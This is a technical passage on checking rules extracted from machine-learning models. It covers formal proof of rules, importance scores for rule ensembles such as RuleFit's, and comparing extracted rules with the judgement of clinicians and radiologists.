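### Proving a rule

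Fidelity and stability are both measured on samples of cases. If the model gives the stated prediction for each of 300 random cases that satisfy a rule's conditions, up to 1% of such cases could still be exceptions, at 95% confidence. Formal methods can rule out exceptions altogether. They search for an input that satisfies the conditions but gets a different prediction, and showing that none exists proves the rule.

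The single unit in Craven's small network outputs yes when its total exceeds 9. One sum proves that it does so whenever inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, because the total is then at least 10, whatever inputs 3 and 4 are. If the rule omits the condition on input 5, the search returns a counterexample with input 3 off and input 5 on.

A similar bound works for gradient boosting. For each tree, a program finds the lowest output among the leaves that the rule's conditions allow, then adds up these outputs. If the sum is above the decision threshold, the rule is proved. If it isn't, the result is unclear, because one tree's lowest leaf may require an income below 20,000 while another's requires an income above 25,000. The program then has to search for combinations of leaves that a single input can reach.

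Rules take longer to check against networks with several layers. In most modern networks, each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its total on unchanged. Fixing which units do which reduces the network to a linear formula that a program can check quickly. But if the rule's conditions leave 50 units undecided, there are over a quadrillion combinations. Good solvers eliminate most of them early, but the worst-case checking time still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. Thrun's method of narrowing the range of each unit's activation is faster, but may fail to prove a rule that is true. Extracting the rules in the first place is also hard. Zhou notes that it is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known method is fast on all of them.

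Most extracted rules would fail such a test, since a rule with 95% precision against the model has exceptions by definition. Adding conditions until the proof succeeds makes the rule longer and lowers its coverage. A counterexample may also be an impossible case, unless someone specifies which inputs are possible. Proving one rule also doesn't show how many of the model's "not repay" predictions the rule accounts for, or whether those predictions are correct.

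### Revising the rules when the model contradicts them

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a standard between sampling and proof. They borrow it from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must agree with everything observed but need not be true of what can't be observed. For a black-box model, a surrogate must match every recorded prediction, and its maintainers must revise it as soon as a new prediction contradicts it. They also keep the recorded cases, the revision procedure and its documentation so that an outsider can check them.

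Their algorithm, CoBoT, represents each rule as a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on up to three inputs. For each case, it uses LIME, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction, to pick the three inputs that did most to support the prediction. Each combination of inputs has its own collection of boxes. CoBoT then looks for the box that contains the case:

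- If the combination of inputs is new, it creates a box for the case.
- If no box contains the case, it tries to stretch a box with the right prediction, and creates a new one if that would cause a conflict.
- If the box has the wrong prediction, it breaks up the box and reassigns its cases.

If two cases have the same values on the chosen inputs but different predictions, three inputs are too few. CoBoT then allows a fourth and rebuilds everything from the recorded cases.

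Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. After 4,177 cases, CoBoT had 20 boxes spread over 16 combinations of inputs, and three inputs per box were still enough. Only 187 cases (4.5%) required a revision. The network classified just 64% of cases correctly, so the boxes also reproduce many of its mistakes, as an auditor would want.

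A list of all 4,177 cases would also agree perfectly with the record, so the achievement is doing it with 20 boxes. But these boxes can't make predictions by themselves. To find the right collection of boxes, CoBoT first needs the model's prediction and then LIME's scores for it, which in this trial required 5,000 altered copies of each case. Because the model's answer helps to choose the box that is supposed to reproduce it, the 20 boxes are not comparable with 20 ordinary rules.

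Using LIME addresses the problem of rules that match the model's predictions but rely on different inputs, because it ties each box to inputs that seem to matter to the model. However, LIME's scores are also estimates, so errors in them can tie a box to the wrong inputs. Müller and colleagues don't guarantee that the rules will hold for cases CoBoT hasn't yet seen, but the log of revisions gives some idea of how often new cases will require a revision. The record applies only to one fixed model. If its owner retrains the model, the old inputs can be reused as queries, but the owner has to generate the predictions and boxes again.

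## How rules are ranked by importance

An extracted rule base can be too long to check rule by rule. Wu and colleagues, for example, started with 77 rules for sepsis patients. People therefore rank the rules by a score and read from the top, and the order depends heavily on the score they choose.

### What each score measures

Neither coverage nor precision accounts for how common the predicted outcome is. A rule that predicts "repay" with 95% precision is useless if 95% of all applicants repay. Lift corrects for this by dividing the rule's precision by the share of all cases that have the predicted outcome. In the example of ten loan applicants, the rule for "not repay" has a precision of 60%, and 40% of all applicants did not repay, so its lift is 1.5. A lift of 1 would mean that applicants who meet the rule's conditions fail to repay as often as applicants overall.

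Lift can be very high for rules that cover almost nobody. The rule "at least four missed payments, predict not repay" covers only applicant 7, who did not repay. Its lift is 2.5, the highest possible here, but it rests on one person. The phi coefficient also counts the cases that a rule misses. It is the correlation between meeting the conditions A and having the predicted outcome C:

φ = (P(A and C) − P(A)P(C)) / √(P(A)P(C)(1 − P(A))(1 − P(C))).

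The original loan rule has a phi of (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.245 = 0.41. The rule about four missed payments has the same phi, although the two rules have very different lifts.

All these scores judge a rule by itself. Other scores measure its role in the ensemble or the rule base:

- Frequency is the share of trees in a forest that contain the rule, which SIRUS uses to select rules. It shows how reliably the tree-growing algorithm finds the same pattern, but a frequent rule may make little difference to the prediction.
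- The size of the coefficient, in a weighted rule base such as RuleFit's, shows how far the prediction moves when the rule applies and the other rules stay in place.
- The loss on removal shows how much worse the rule base does without the rule.
- The firing rate in use is the share of new cases to which the rule applies. A rule "fires" for a case that satisfies its conditions.

The loss from removing a rule depends on whether it is measured in accuracy or fidelity. Without its only rule, the loan rule base predicts "repay" for everyone. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and its fidelity to the model falls from 90% to 60%. A bank that wants good predictions would therefore score the rule at 10 points, while an auditor who wants to describe the model would score it at 30.

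The firing rate can differ greatly from coverage in the training data. If most new applicants earn well over 30,000, a rule that covered half the old applicants may rarely fire. In a rule list, the bank should count only the cases that the rule decides, which it can do before it knows any outcomes. A rule that rarely fires can still be important, since a rule for a rare emergency should seldom fire.

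### RuleFit's two scores

A coefficient doesn't show how much a rule matters across the whole dataset. As *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019) explains, the effect on the predictions also depends on how much rule membership varies between cases. A rule that covers everyone adds the same amount to every prediction, so it can't explain any difference between them. Friedman and Popescu therefore multiply the coefficient's absolute value by the standard deviation of the rule's column of zeros and ones. For a rule k with coefficient aₖ and coverage sₖ, the global score is

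Iₖ = |aₖ| × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)).

The square root is largest, at 0.5, when the rule covers half the cases, and falls to 0.14 when it covers 2% or 98%. A rule that covers 2% of cases gets the same score as its opposite, which covers 98%, because the two are interchangeable in a linear model. For example, "add 1 if income is below 30,000" has the same effect as "subtract 1 if income is at least 30,000" with a starting value that is higher by 1. For linear terms, the score is the coefficient's absolute value times the standard deviation of the input. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes the option of dividing every score by the standard deviation of the outcome, which puts the scores on the scale of standardised regression coefficients.

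Friedman and Popescu also define a score for a single case x:

Iₖ(x) = |aₖ| × |rₖ(x) − sₖ|,

where rₖ(x) is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't. This is how much the prediction for x would change if someone deleted the rule and adjusted the model's constant to keep the average prediction the same.

Suppose rule A, "income below 30,000", has a coefficient of 0.4 and covers 50% of applicants. Rule B, "income below 30,000 and at least four missed payments", has a coefficient of 1.2 and covers 2%. Their global scores are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 1.2 × 0.14 = 0.17.

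| Rule | Coefficient | Coverage | Global score | Score if both rules fire | Score if only A fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.02 |

Rule A ranks higher globally, but for an applicant covered by both rules, B's score is 1.2 × 0.98 = 1.18, almost six times A's. If the bank used the global ranking to explain this applicant's refusal, it would list the less important reason first.

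The global score is the root mean square of the single-case scores, meaning the square root of the average of their squares. Squaring gives extra weight to the few applicants for whom B matters a great deal. A plain average over all applicants would leave A's score at 0.20 but lower B's to 0.05. Friedman and Popescu use the plain average when they score rules for a chosen group of cases, so a rare rule can look much less important in a group score than in the global one.

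Their analysis of house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods includes a real rule much like B. It adds about 10,100 dollars to the predicted value but covers only five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. It scores 36 on a scale where the top term scores 100, and a rule that adds 2,260 dollars in 23% of neighbourhoods scores 35. These scores alone don't show that the first rule describes a few exceptional neighbourhoods and the second a broad pattern, so a ranking should also list coefficients and coverage.

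In medicine, a rule may be informative only at a certain stage of a disease. *A Rule-Based Prognostic Model for Type 1 Diabetes* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2014) applied RuleFit to data from 356 people in the untreated groups of two prevention trials and found ten rules that predicted who would develop the disease. It then modelled the chance that a person satisfies each rule as an S-shaped function of unobserved disease severity, with one parameter for the severity at which the chance reaches 50% and another for how steeply it rises. A rule gives the most information about people near its 50% point, because almost nobody far below that point satisfies the rule and almost everybody far above it does. A trial that recruits people at an early stage may therefore need a different ranking from one that recruits them later.

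### From rules to input variables

Readers often want to know which inputs matter most overall. Friedman and Popescu divide each rule's score equally among the inputs it uses and add up the shares. The score for input j is

Jⱼ = Iⱼ + Σ Iₖ/mₖ,

where Iⱼ is the score of the input's linear term, the sum covers every rule that uses the input, and mₖ is the number of inputs in rule k. With rules A and B and no linear terms, income scores 0.20 + 0.17/2 = 0.28 and missed payments score 0.08. For an applicant covered by both rules, the same calculation gives 0.79 and 0.59.

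The method worked well in a simulation with 5,000 cases and 100 inputs, only eight of which affected the outcome. None of the 92 irrelevant inputs scored more than 5% as high as the relevant ones. However, Friedman and Popescu generated the inputs independently of one another, which makes the task easier than with most real data.

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, show how these sums can mislead. They compare two models with three independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first model adds up two terms:

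- the value of input 1
- 1 if input 3 is at least 0

The second model changes the last term and adds another:

- the value of input 1
- 1 if input 1 is below −1
- 1 if input 3 is at least 0 and input 2 is below 3

The extra rule about input 1 raises the prediction where the linear term is lowest, so it partly cancels that term. This reduces the standard deviation of input 1's total contribution from 1 to 0.81. But input 1's importance score rises from 1 to 1.37, because the formula adds absolute values, which can't cancel.

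Input 2 is almost always below 3, so it hardly affects the second model. It still gets half of the last rule's score, or 0.25, while input 3's score drops from 0.50 to 0.25. The equal split is a convention and doesn't measure what each condition contributes. One way to check a suspicious condition is to delete it and count how many more cases the rule covers.

A rule with several inputs doesn't prove that those inputs interact. Rule B suggests that missed payments count for more when income is low, but other rules may cancel this effect, so Friedman and Popescu recommend testing for interactions in the complete model.

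### Near-duplicate rules

The lasso may keep either of two near-duplicate rules, depending on the sample, and this can change the ranking. Suppose rule A has a near-duplicate, A′, "income below 30,200", and no applicant in the data has an income between the two thresholds. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, which should be 0.4. The lasso penalty is the same whether the 0.4 goes entirely to A, entirely to A′, or is split between them.

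The ranking differs in each case. If A gets the entire coefficient, it scores 0.20 and ranks above B. If A and A′ get 0.2 each, they score 0.10 each and B ranks first with 0.17. If A′ gets the entire coefficient, A drops off the list. The predictions are identical in all three cases, so a person who concludes that B matters more than low income may be relying on an arbitrary split made by the software. With real data, a few applicants between the thresholds would determine how the coefficient is divided.

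Friedman and Popescu's Boston results include two nearly identical rules. One requires more than 6.62 rooms on average and a pollution level below 0.67, and the other requires more than 6.64 rooms and the same pollution level. They score 35 and 19 for importance, ranking fourth and eighth. As a single rule, they would score about 54 and rank second.

Removal scores have the opposite weakness if someone refits the coefficients after each deletion. Deleting A then doesn't make the predictions worse, because A′ takes over its coefficient, and the same happens if A′ is deleted instead. Both rules look unimportant even though low income matters. Deleting similar rules as a group avoids this.

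Resampling shows how much of a ranking is arbitrary:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement. It will contain about 63% of the original cases, some of them several times.
2. Repeat the whole procedure, including growing the trees, selecting the rules and computing the scores.
3. Group rules that cover nearly the same cases and affect the prediction in the same direction, and add up the scores in each group.
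4. After 100 or so repetitions, report how often each group appears and the range of its ranks.

If low income ranks between first and third in nearly every repetition, its high position is fairly secure, but if its rank varies from first to fortieth, the original order means little.

Spadaccini and colleagues point out that RuleFit uses the same data to create the rules and to weight them. Because RuleFit chooses rules that fit that data well, resampling only the coefficients understates their uncertainty. The researchers' own method, RuleSHAP, adds random noise to the outcomes each time it grows a tree, which makes the rules less dependent on the details of one dataset.

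### Testing a score against chance

Spadaccini and colleagues explain that an input isn't necessarily important just because the confidence interval for its RuleFit score excludes zero. The scores can't be negative, and in a Bayesian version of RuleFit the estimated coefficients are practically never exactly zero, so even an irrelevant input gets an interval entirely above zero. In a simulation with another importance score, for random forests, irrelevant inputs came out as significant under this kind of test in 2,438 of 2,500 cases.

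RuleSHAP replaces the scores with Shapley values, which can be positive or negative. For a single case, the prediction starts at the average and changes as the inputs are revealed one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, over all possible orders. RuleSHAP computes this value for many plausible sets of coefficients and treats the effect as significant if the resulting interval excludes zero. In the paper's simulations, it recovered the real effects and generally did not flag irrelevant inputs.

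A simpler option is to measure how high scores get by chance. One can shuffle the outcomes among the cases, rerun the whole procedure with the same settings and record the highest score. Real rules should score well above that. Friedman and Popescu use a related test for combinations of inputs. They fit a model in which every rule uses a single input, shuffle its errors among the cases and add them back to its predictions. The resulting artificial outcomes contain no combined effects, so a combination counts as real only if it is clearly stronger in the original data. In their simulation, ten such datasets were enough to identify the one group of three inputs and the one pair that acted together.

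### Do high-scoring rules interest experts?

A rule can score well even if an expert learns nothing new from it. Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, give the example "if the patient is pregnant, the patient is female". They also cite medical research in which rules with a precision of only 40% to 60% gave doctors new insights.

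In *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2004) compared 39 scores with the judgement of one medical expert. The expert labelled rules about the course of hepatitis as especially interesting, interesting, not understandable or not interesting. Ohsaki and colleagues then ranked the rules by each score and gave each label to as many rules as the expert had. If the expert had called three rules especially interesting, for example, the top three on each score got that label. They measured agreement mainly by the share of interesting rules found and the share of all labels that matched.

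Ohsaki and colleagues tested how well 39 scores matched one expert's interest in rules, over two rounds. Recall, the share of cases with the predicted outcome that the rule covers, did best in the first round but came ninth in the second. Credibility came first in the second round after coming 34th in the first. Precision came 19th and then 37th. Six scores, including recall, did well in both rounds, which the researchers took as a sign that statistics can partly predict an expert's interest. But with so many scores and only one expert, some would do well by luck.

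The first round also affected the second. Some rules in the first round led the expert to suspect that the liver enzyme GPT rises and falls in a three-year cycle, contrary to accepted medical opinion, and in the second round he looked for rules that supported this idea. *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures in Medical Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (2007), which tested 40 scores on meningitis and hepatitis rules, found that the scores' performance depended on how certain the expert's hypothesis was. Five scores, not including recall, did reasonably well on both diseases.

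Carvalho and colleagues used more varied data, from eight Brazilian datasets with one expert for each. They used five algorithms to produce between 232 and 20,253 rules per dataset. They ranked the rules by the average of 11 scores and showed the expert three from the top, three from the middle and three from the bottom. The expert rated each rule 1 if it was already known, 2 if it added a little and 3 if it was truly new. The table shows how two of the scores correlated with these ratings, with positive numbers meaning agreement. The last column gives the number of the 11 scores with a correlation of at least 0.6, which Carvalho and colleagues considered strong.

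| Dataset | Phi coefficient | Lift | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care patients | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Computer science admission exam | 0.91 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Computer science students' registration | 0.69 | 0.85 | 9 |
| Information management admission exam | 0.97 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Researchers' publications | 0.48 | −0.28 | 1 |
| Census, Curitiba | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Census, Londrina | −0.01 | 0.61 | 1 |
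| Census, Rio Branco do Ivaí | −0.45 | 0.22 | 1 |

Only 31 of the 88 correlations were strong, and 26 of those came from the three datasets about students. The phi coefficient had the best average rank, but its lead over most of the other scores was not significant. On the Rio Branco data, the expert tended to prefer the rules that phi ranked low.

Even these results may be too favourable. With nine rules, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so some of the strong ones could be due to chance. Two perfect correlations were calculated from only two rules each, which almost guarantees a perfect result. Choosing rules from the top, middle and bottom also makes the task easier than users' actual task of picking interesting rules from many with high scores.

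More recent work on scores doesn't always involve experts. *A novel lift adjustment methodology* (2025) proposes several adjusted versions of lift and evaluates them on real and synthetic data with statistical tests. Such tests can show that a score behaves consistently, but not that anyone would be interested in the rules it ranks highest. It is also difficult to check whether a score finds the true patterns. *Objectively evaluating interestingness measures* notes that nobody knows the true patterns in the usual benchmark datasets, and that an early program for generating artificial data produced data unlike real data. For now, a sensible approach is to show experts rules that rank high on several scores, along with a few chosen at random to see what the scores miss.

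### Why a high rank doesn't make a rule causal

An importance score describes how a rule affects predictions, not what would happen if someone changed one of the rule's conditions in the real world. The Boston rule for Back Bay and Beacon Hill requires a location very close to employment centres, few residents of low social status and more than 17.9 pupils per teacher. It has by far the largest coefficient among the top rules, but that is no reason to expect house prices to rise if schools had fewer teachers. The conditions happen to pick out five expensive neighbourhoods, and other high-ranking rules in the same model associate more pupils per teacher with lower prices.

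An input can also rank high without influencing the outcome. Friedman and Popescu note that such an input can still be useful for prediction if it correlates with an influential one that is missing from the model. Wu and colleagues found that bilirubin was among the most important predictors of death from sepsis. A high level can be a sign of a failing liver, so lowering it without treating the cause might not prevent death. Shapley values don't solve this problem, since they describe how changing the inputs affects the model's prediction, not how treatment would affect the patient.

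*Survival causal rule ensemble method considering the main effect* (2023) and *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025) adapt RuleFit to estimate how a treatment's effect differs between patients. The first also redefines the importance scores so that a high-ranking rule marks a group for whom the treatment works unusually well or badly. Whether these estimates are causal depends on how patients came to receive the treatment. If doctors assigned it at random, differences in outcome can reveal its effect. If they gave it mainly to the sickest patients, the analysis has to account for everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome. Even then, a rule that a drug works better in patients over 60 may help a doctor decide who should get it, but it doesn't show that age itself is the reason.

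## Comparing extracted rules with expert knowledge

An importance score measures how much a rule matters to the predictions, but not whether the rule fits existing knowledge of the subject. The two main ways to check this are to write that knowledge down as constraints and count how often the rules violate them, and to ask experts to judge the rules.

### Counting violated constraints

The most common constraints concern the direction in which an input may affect a prediction. A lender may require that, with everything else equal, more debt never changes a prediction from "not repay" to "repay". This is called a monotonicity constraint, and people who predict bankruptcies, house prices or cancer often have similar expectations. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposed judging models by justifiability as well as accuracy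 and comprehensibility. It classified the constraints that domain knowledge can supply, introduced a metric for justifiability, and applied it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company.

An invented example with a simple count of violations shows what any such metric has to deal with. Suppose a lender has extracted this rule base:

- If debt is above 30,000 and the applicant has missed at least two payments, predict "not repay".
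- If debt is between 10,000 and 30,000 and income is below 30,000, predict "not repay".
- Otherwise, predict "repay".

Both rules with conditions count debt against the applicant, so a lender who read them one at a time would probably accept them. The lender would see the problem only in a table of all the combinations.

| Income | Missed payments | Debt below 10,000 | Debt 10,000 to 30,000 | Debt above 30,000 |
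|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30,000 | 0 or 1 | repay | not repay | repay |
| Below 30,000 | 2 or more | repay | not repay | not repay |
| At least 30,000 | 0 or 1 | repay | repay | repay |
| At least 30,000 | 2 or more | repay | repay | not repay |

In the first row, the prediction for an applicant who owes 25,000 is "not repay", but it changes to "repay" if the debt rises to 35,000. This is one violation among the eight steps from one debt level to the next, or 12.5%. If the lender also has constraints on income and missed payments, there are 12 more steps to check, none of which is a violation, and the share falls to 5%. But if 30% of all applicants belong in the first row, the fault is much more serious than a user would guess from the 5%. Users therefore learn little from a justifiability score unless they know which constraints it includes and how it weights them.

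*Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) arranges credit-scoring rules from a neural network in tables of this kind. It also presents the rules as decision diagrams, which resemble trees but allow branches to rejoin, and compares how compact the two formats are. Compactness matters because a full table grows quickly. Ten inputs with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, so a program has to search for the violations.

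An organisation that wants to replace its model can drop the upper limit on debt from the second rule, which corrects the one wrong cell. An auditor should first copy real applications from the first row, raise the debt in the copies and query the model. If the model's prediction also changes to "repay", the violation comes from the model, and correcting the rule would hide it. If the prediction stays the same, the extraction method introduced the fault.

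### Rules from a radiologist and rules from data

Monotonicity can also make it easier to collect an expert's knowledge. *Prototype internet consultation system for radiologists* (Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues, 1998) compared a radiologist's rules for judging calcifications with rules learned from past cases. Calcifications are small calcium deposits that show up on mammograms and can be a sign of breast cancer. The paper described them by 11 features, such as their number and the irregularity of their shapes. Even if each feature is only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", there are 2,048 combinations, far too many to ask a radiologist about.

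Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, explain how monotonicity reduces the number of questions an expert must answer. Suppose there are three warning signs, and the expert says that the third alone is enough for a biopsy. Any patient with the third sign then needs a biopsy, whatever other signs are present, so one answer settles four of the eight combinations. If the expert says that a combination is not enough, removing signs from it can't make it enough, so those smaller combinations are settled too. By also grouping the features into a hierarchy, Kovalerchuk and colleagues needed only about 40 questions. This reduction depends on assuming that an extra warning sign never makes a case less suspicious, so this kind of interview can't reveal an exception.

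One of the radiologist's rules classed a case as highly suspicious if it had many calcifications per square centimetre, a large total number of them and markedly irregular shapes. The researchers obtained the other rules from 156 cases, 77 of them malignant. A set of 44 rules was right on 82% of the cases it classified in tests on cases left out of the training data. The 18 most reliable rules classified only 91 cases and got three of them wrong.

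The radiologist then commented on three of the rules from the data.

| Conditions | Prediction | Accuracy on test cases | Radiologist's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 calcifications, volume above 5 cm³, moderate density | Malignant | 100% | Might have promise, but risky |
| Marked variation in shape, 10 to 20 calcifications per cm², moderately irregular shapes | Malignant | 100% | Would trust it |
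| Moderate variation in size, mild variation in shape, mildly irregular shapes | Benign | 93% | Would trust it |

The radiologist trusted a rule that made some errors on the test cases but had doubts about one that made none. This may be because both trusted rules use the shape of the calcifications and the risky one doesn't, but three rules are too few to tell. Taken alone, the second rule would also fail a monotonicity check, because it stops applying above 20 calcifications per square centimetre. Another rule might cover those cases, and the radiologist may have assumed so. These opinions come from one radiologist, who was also on the research team.

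Later mammography studies used expert judgement to choose which rules to investigate further. In *Knowledge Discovery from Structured Mammography Reports Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Burnside, Davis and colleagues (2005) found two rules that a specialist considered interesting, then checked them against the same data. *Validation of Results from Knowledge Discovery* describes a stronger design, because data from new patients can show that a rule is wrong even if a radiologist finds it convincing. A program learned 80 rules from 62,219 abnormalities on mammograms, and a radiologist picked out the potentially interesting ones. High density of a breast mass appeared in 24% of the rules. The researchers then collected data on 180 consecutive biopsies to test whether density was associated with cancer in new patients.

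### Rating rules without seeing the outcomes

An expert who knows a rule was accurate may look for reasons to agree with it. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by asking clinicians to estimate the risk for each rule without telling them how many of the patients had died.

Gennatas and colleagues used RuleFit to predict death in hospital from 17 inputs, with data from 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. RuleFit selected 126 rules with three to five inputs each. On test cases, the rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for patients who died and for those who survived) of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. Because RuleFit learns from actual outcomes, a clinician who disagreed with a rule was disputing the data rather than a black-box model.

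Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated all 126 rules on a website that showed the rules one at a time in random order. For each input in a rule, they saw the typical value and range among the patients the rule covered and among all patients. They then chose one of five answers, from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", to describe how belonging to the group the rule covered affects the risk of death. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Asking about 126 groups of patients was far more practical than asking about 24,508 individuals.

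Gennatas and colleagues averaged the 15 answers for each rule and ranked the rules from lowest to highest perceived risk. They also ranked them by the share of covered patients who died. The measure of disagreement is

Δ = observed rank − clinicians' rank.

For example, if a rule ranks 100th by the clinicians' answers and 51st by its observed death rate, Δ is −49, which means the clinicians overestimated these patients' risk. Ranks make the two scales comparable, since an answer such as "moderately increase" has no fixed percentage. However, a small difference in risk can move a rule many places if other rules have similar death rates.

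The clinicians generally judged the rules well. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ranking, the average death rate rose from each group to the next. The researchers then examined the 12 most disputed rules, six in each direction.

| Rules | Clinicians' estimate of risk | Patients covered | Probable reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | Too high | Reduced coma scores, no very fast heart rate | Not established |
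| 2, 5 | Too high | Elderly, but otherwise in fairly good condition | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| 6 | Too high | Very low coma scores, fast heart rate | Misleading coma scores |
| 7, 8, 10, 11 | Too low | High blood urea or bilirubin | Clinicians underestimated these signs |
| 9, 12 | Too low | High oxygen ratio | Missing oxygen values filled in with the average |

### Two faults in the data

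Rule 6 led the researchers to a problem with the recorded scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. A very low score normally means the patient is deeply unconscious and gravely ill, so the clinicians expected many deaths. However, staff can't properly assess responsiveness in intubated patients, who have a breathing tube in the windpipe. The database gave these patients the lowest possible score, whatever their condition.

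The original data didn't record who was intubated, so Gennatas and colleagues recovered this information from a later release of the database. Among the 1,236 patients with a low score who were not intubated, 28% had died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, they made up 84% of the low-score group and brought its overall death rate down to about 20%. The clinicians were right about what a genuine low score means, but many of the recorded low scores were not genuine. The same problem may have affected rules 1, 3 and 4, since they also cover patients with low recorded scores.

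Rules 9 and 12 concern the ratio between the oxygen in a patient's blood and the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a sign that the lungs are working well, so the clinicians expected few deaths. But 54% of patients had no recorded value, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two rules required ratios above about 342 and 337, just high enough to exclude everyone with a filled-in value, so they only covered patients with an actual measurement.

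Whether a patient had a measurement depended largely on intubation. Of the patients without a measurement, 6% were intubated, compared with 60% of those with one. Among patients with a ratio above 337, the death rate was 4.6% for those who were not intubated and 13% for those who were. About 60% of this group were intubated, so its overall death rate was about 10%. The rule reflected a difference in treatment, while the clinicians were judging how well the patients' lungs worked.

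A comparison of which inputs mattered most would not have revealed this problem. The oxygen ratio was the most important input both in a random forest that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' answers. In *Machine learning models’ assessment*, Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024) use this kind of comparison to judge whether models of heart patients' risk agree with clinical evidence. They correlate a ranking of the inputs by importance with a ranking based on clinical evidence. A model can score well on this test even if an input matters to its predictions for a different reason than it matters to doctors, as with the oxygen ratio.

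The researchers used the ratings to decide which rules to investigate, but they needed other information to find the causes of disagreement. The database's maintainers confirmed how they had coded the coma scores, and two other researchers, Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, had told Gennatas and colleagues about the problem with filling in oxygen values. Disagreement did not prove that the data were faulty. Of the 12 most disputed rules, the researchers traced three to faults in the data and attributed six to mistakes by the clinicians.

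### Removing the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues next tested whether the ratings could improve predictions. They sorted the rules into five groups by the size of the disagreement, ignoring its direction, and removed one group after another, beginning with the most disputed. After each step they retrained the model on 70% of the original patients and tested it on three sets of data:

- the other 30% of the original patients
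- the original patients again, but with input values that the database's maintainers had regenerated from the raw records
- new patients from the same hospital, treated between 2008 and 2012

On the original data, removing rules made the predictions worse. This was expected, because RuleFit had chosen every rule for its ability to predict deaths in those data, and a pattern caused by miscoding still predicts them as long as the coding stays the same. On both the regenerated and the later data, removing the most disputed rules improved the predictions. However, when only the 53 rules that best fitted the clinicians' expectations were left, performance fell there too, because they were no longer enough to describe the patients.

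The ratings also reduced how much training data the model needed. With only the two least disputed groups of rules, it approached its best performance on the regenerated data after training on about 400 patients, compared with about 800 with all the rules. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the model on the new release.

These results suggest that clinicians can help identify patterns that won't last. But the study compared a shortened rule base with the full one. Testing an equally short random selection of rules would show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' knowledge rather than from using fewer rules. All the patients also came from one hospital. Gennatas and colleagues say that a proper application needs separate data, ideally from another institution, to decide how many rules to remove. If those data contain the same faults as the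 training data, ignoring the clinicians will appear to be the best choice.

Removing a rule completely is a crude response to a disagreement, since the rules about urea and bilirubin were probably right. In a softer version of the method, every rule stays available but disputed ones pay a higher penalty. It minimises the prediction error plus

λ Σₖ (1 + γ|Δₖ| / (sₖ + 4s_max)) cₖ²,

where cₖ is the coefficient of rule k, sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers about it, and s_max is the largest such standard deviation. A higher γ gives more weight to the clinicians' view. The penalty is lower if the clinicians disagreed with one another, but this makes little difference. The denominator always lies between 4 and 5 times s_max, so even the greatest disagreement among them reduces the extra penalty by only a fifth. The softer version gave similar results.

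Both versions are meant for building a better predictor, not for auditing an existing model, which would go on using the faulty patterns.

### Letting experts edit the rules

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave experts a larger role. Their system warns intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may become unstable within three hours. They trained it on second-by-second measurements of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen from patients in Guangzhou. The full dataset, including test patients, covered 1,702 people and about 628,000 hours.

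A random forest produced 3,198 rules, which the lasso cut to 389. Experts then helped reduce the rules to 180 and rewrite them. The system raises an alarm if any of the final rules applies. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events the system catches. On test patients from the same hospital, F1 was 0.48 with all the rules, 0.52 after the lasso and 0.56 after the experts' work.

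The experts' work had three stages. In the first, three experts scored each of the 389 rules from 1 (poor agreement with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong agreement), and the researchers averaged the scores. They dropped a rule only if its average was 1 and its accuracy was in the lowest third. A rule therefore stayed in if any expert scored it above 1, and more accurate rules stayed in even if all three experts scored them 1.

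This criterion can't explain the whole reduction. A third of 389 is about 130, so at least 259 rules should have remained, but only 180 did. Wang and colleagues also mention excluding rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may explain some or all of the difference.

In the second stage, a panel of 15 experts reviewed the 180 rules. For each rule, they saw the training cases that had triggered it, including the measurements from the preceding three hours. They could change or add conditions, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. Finally, a program searched for the best thresholds for the rewritten rules.

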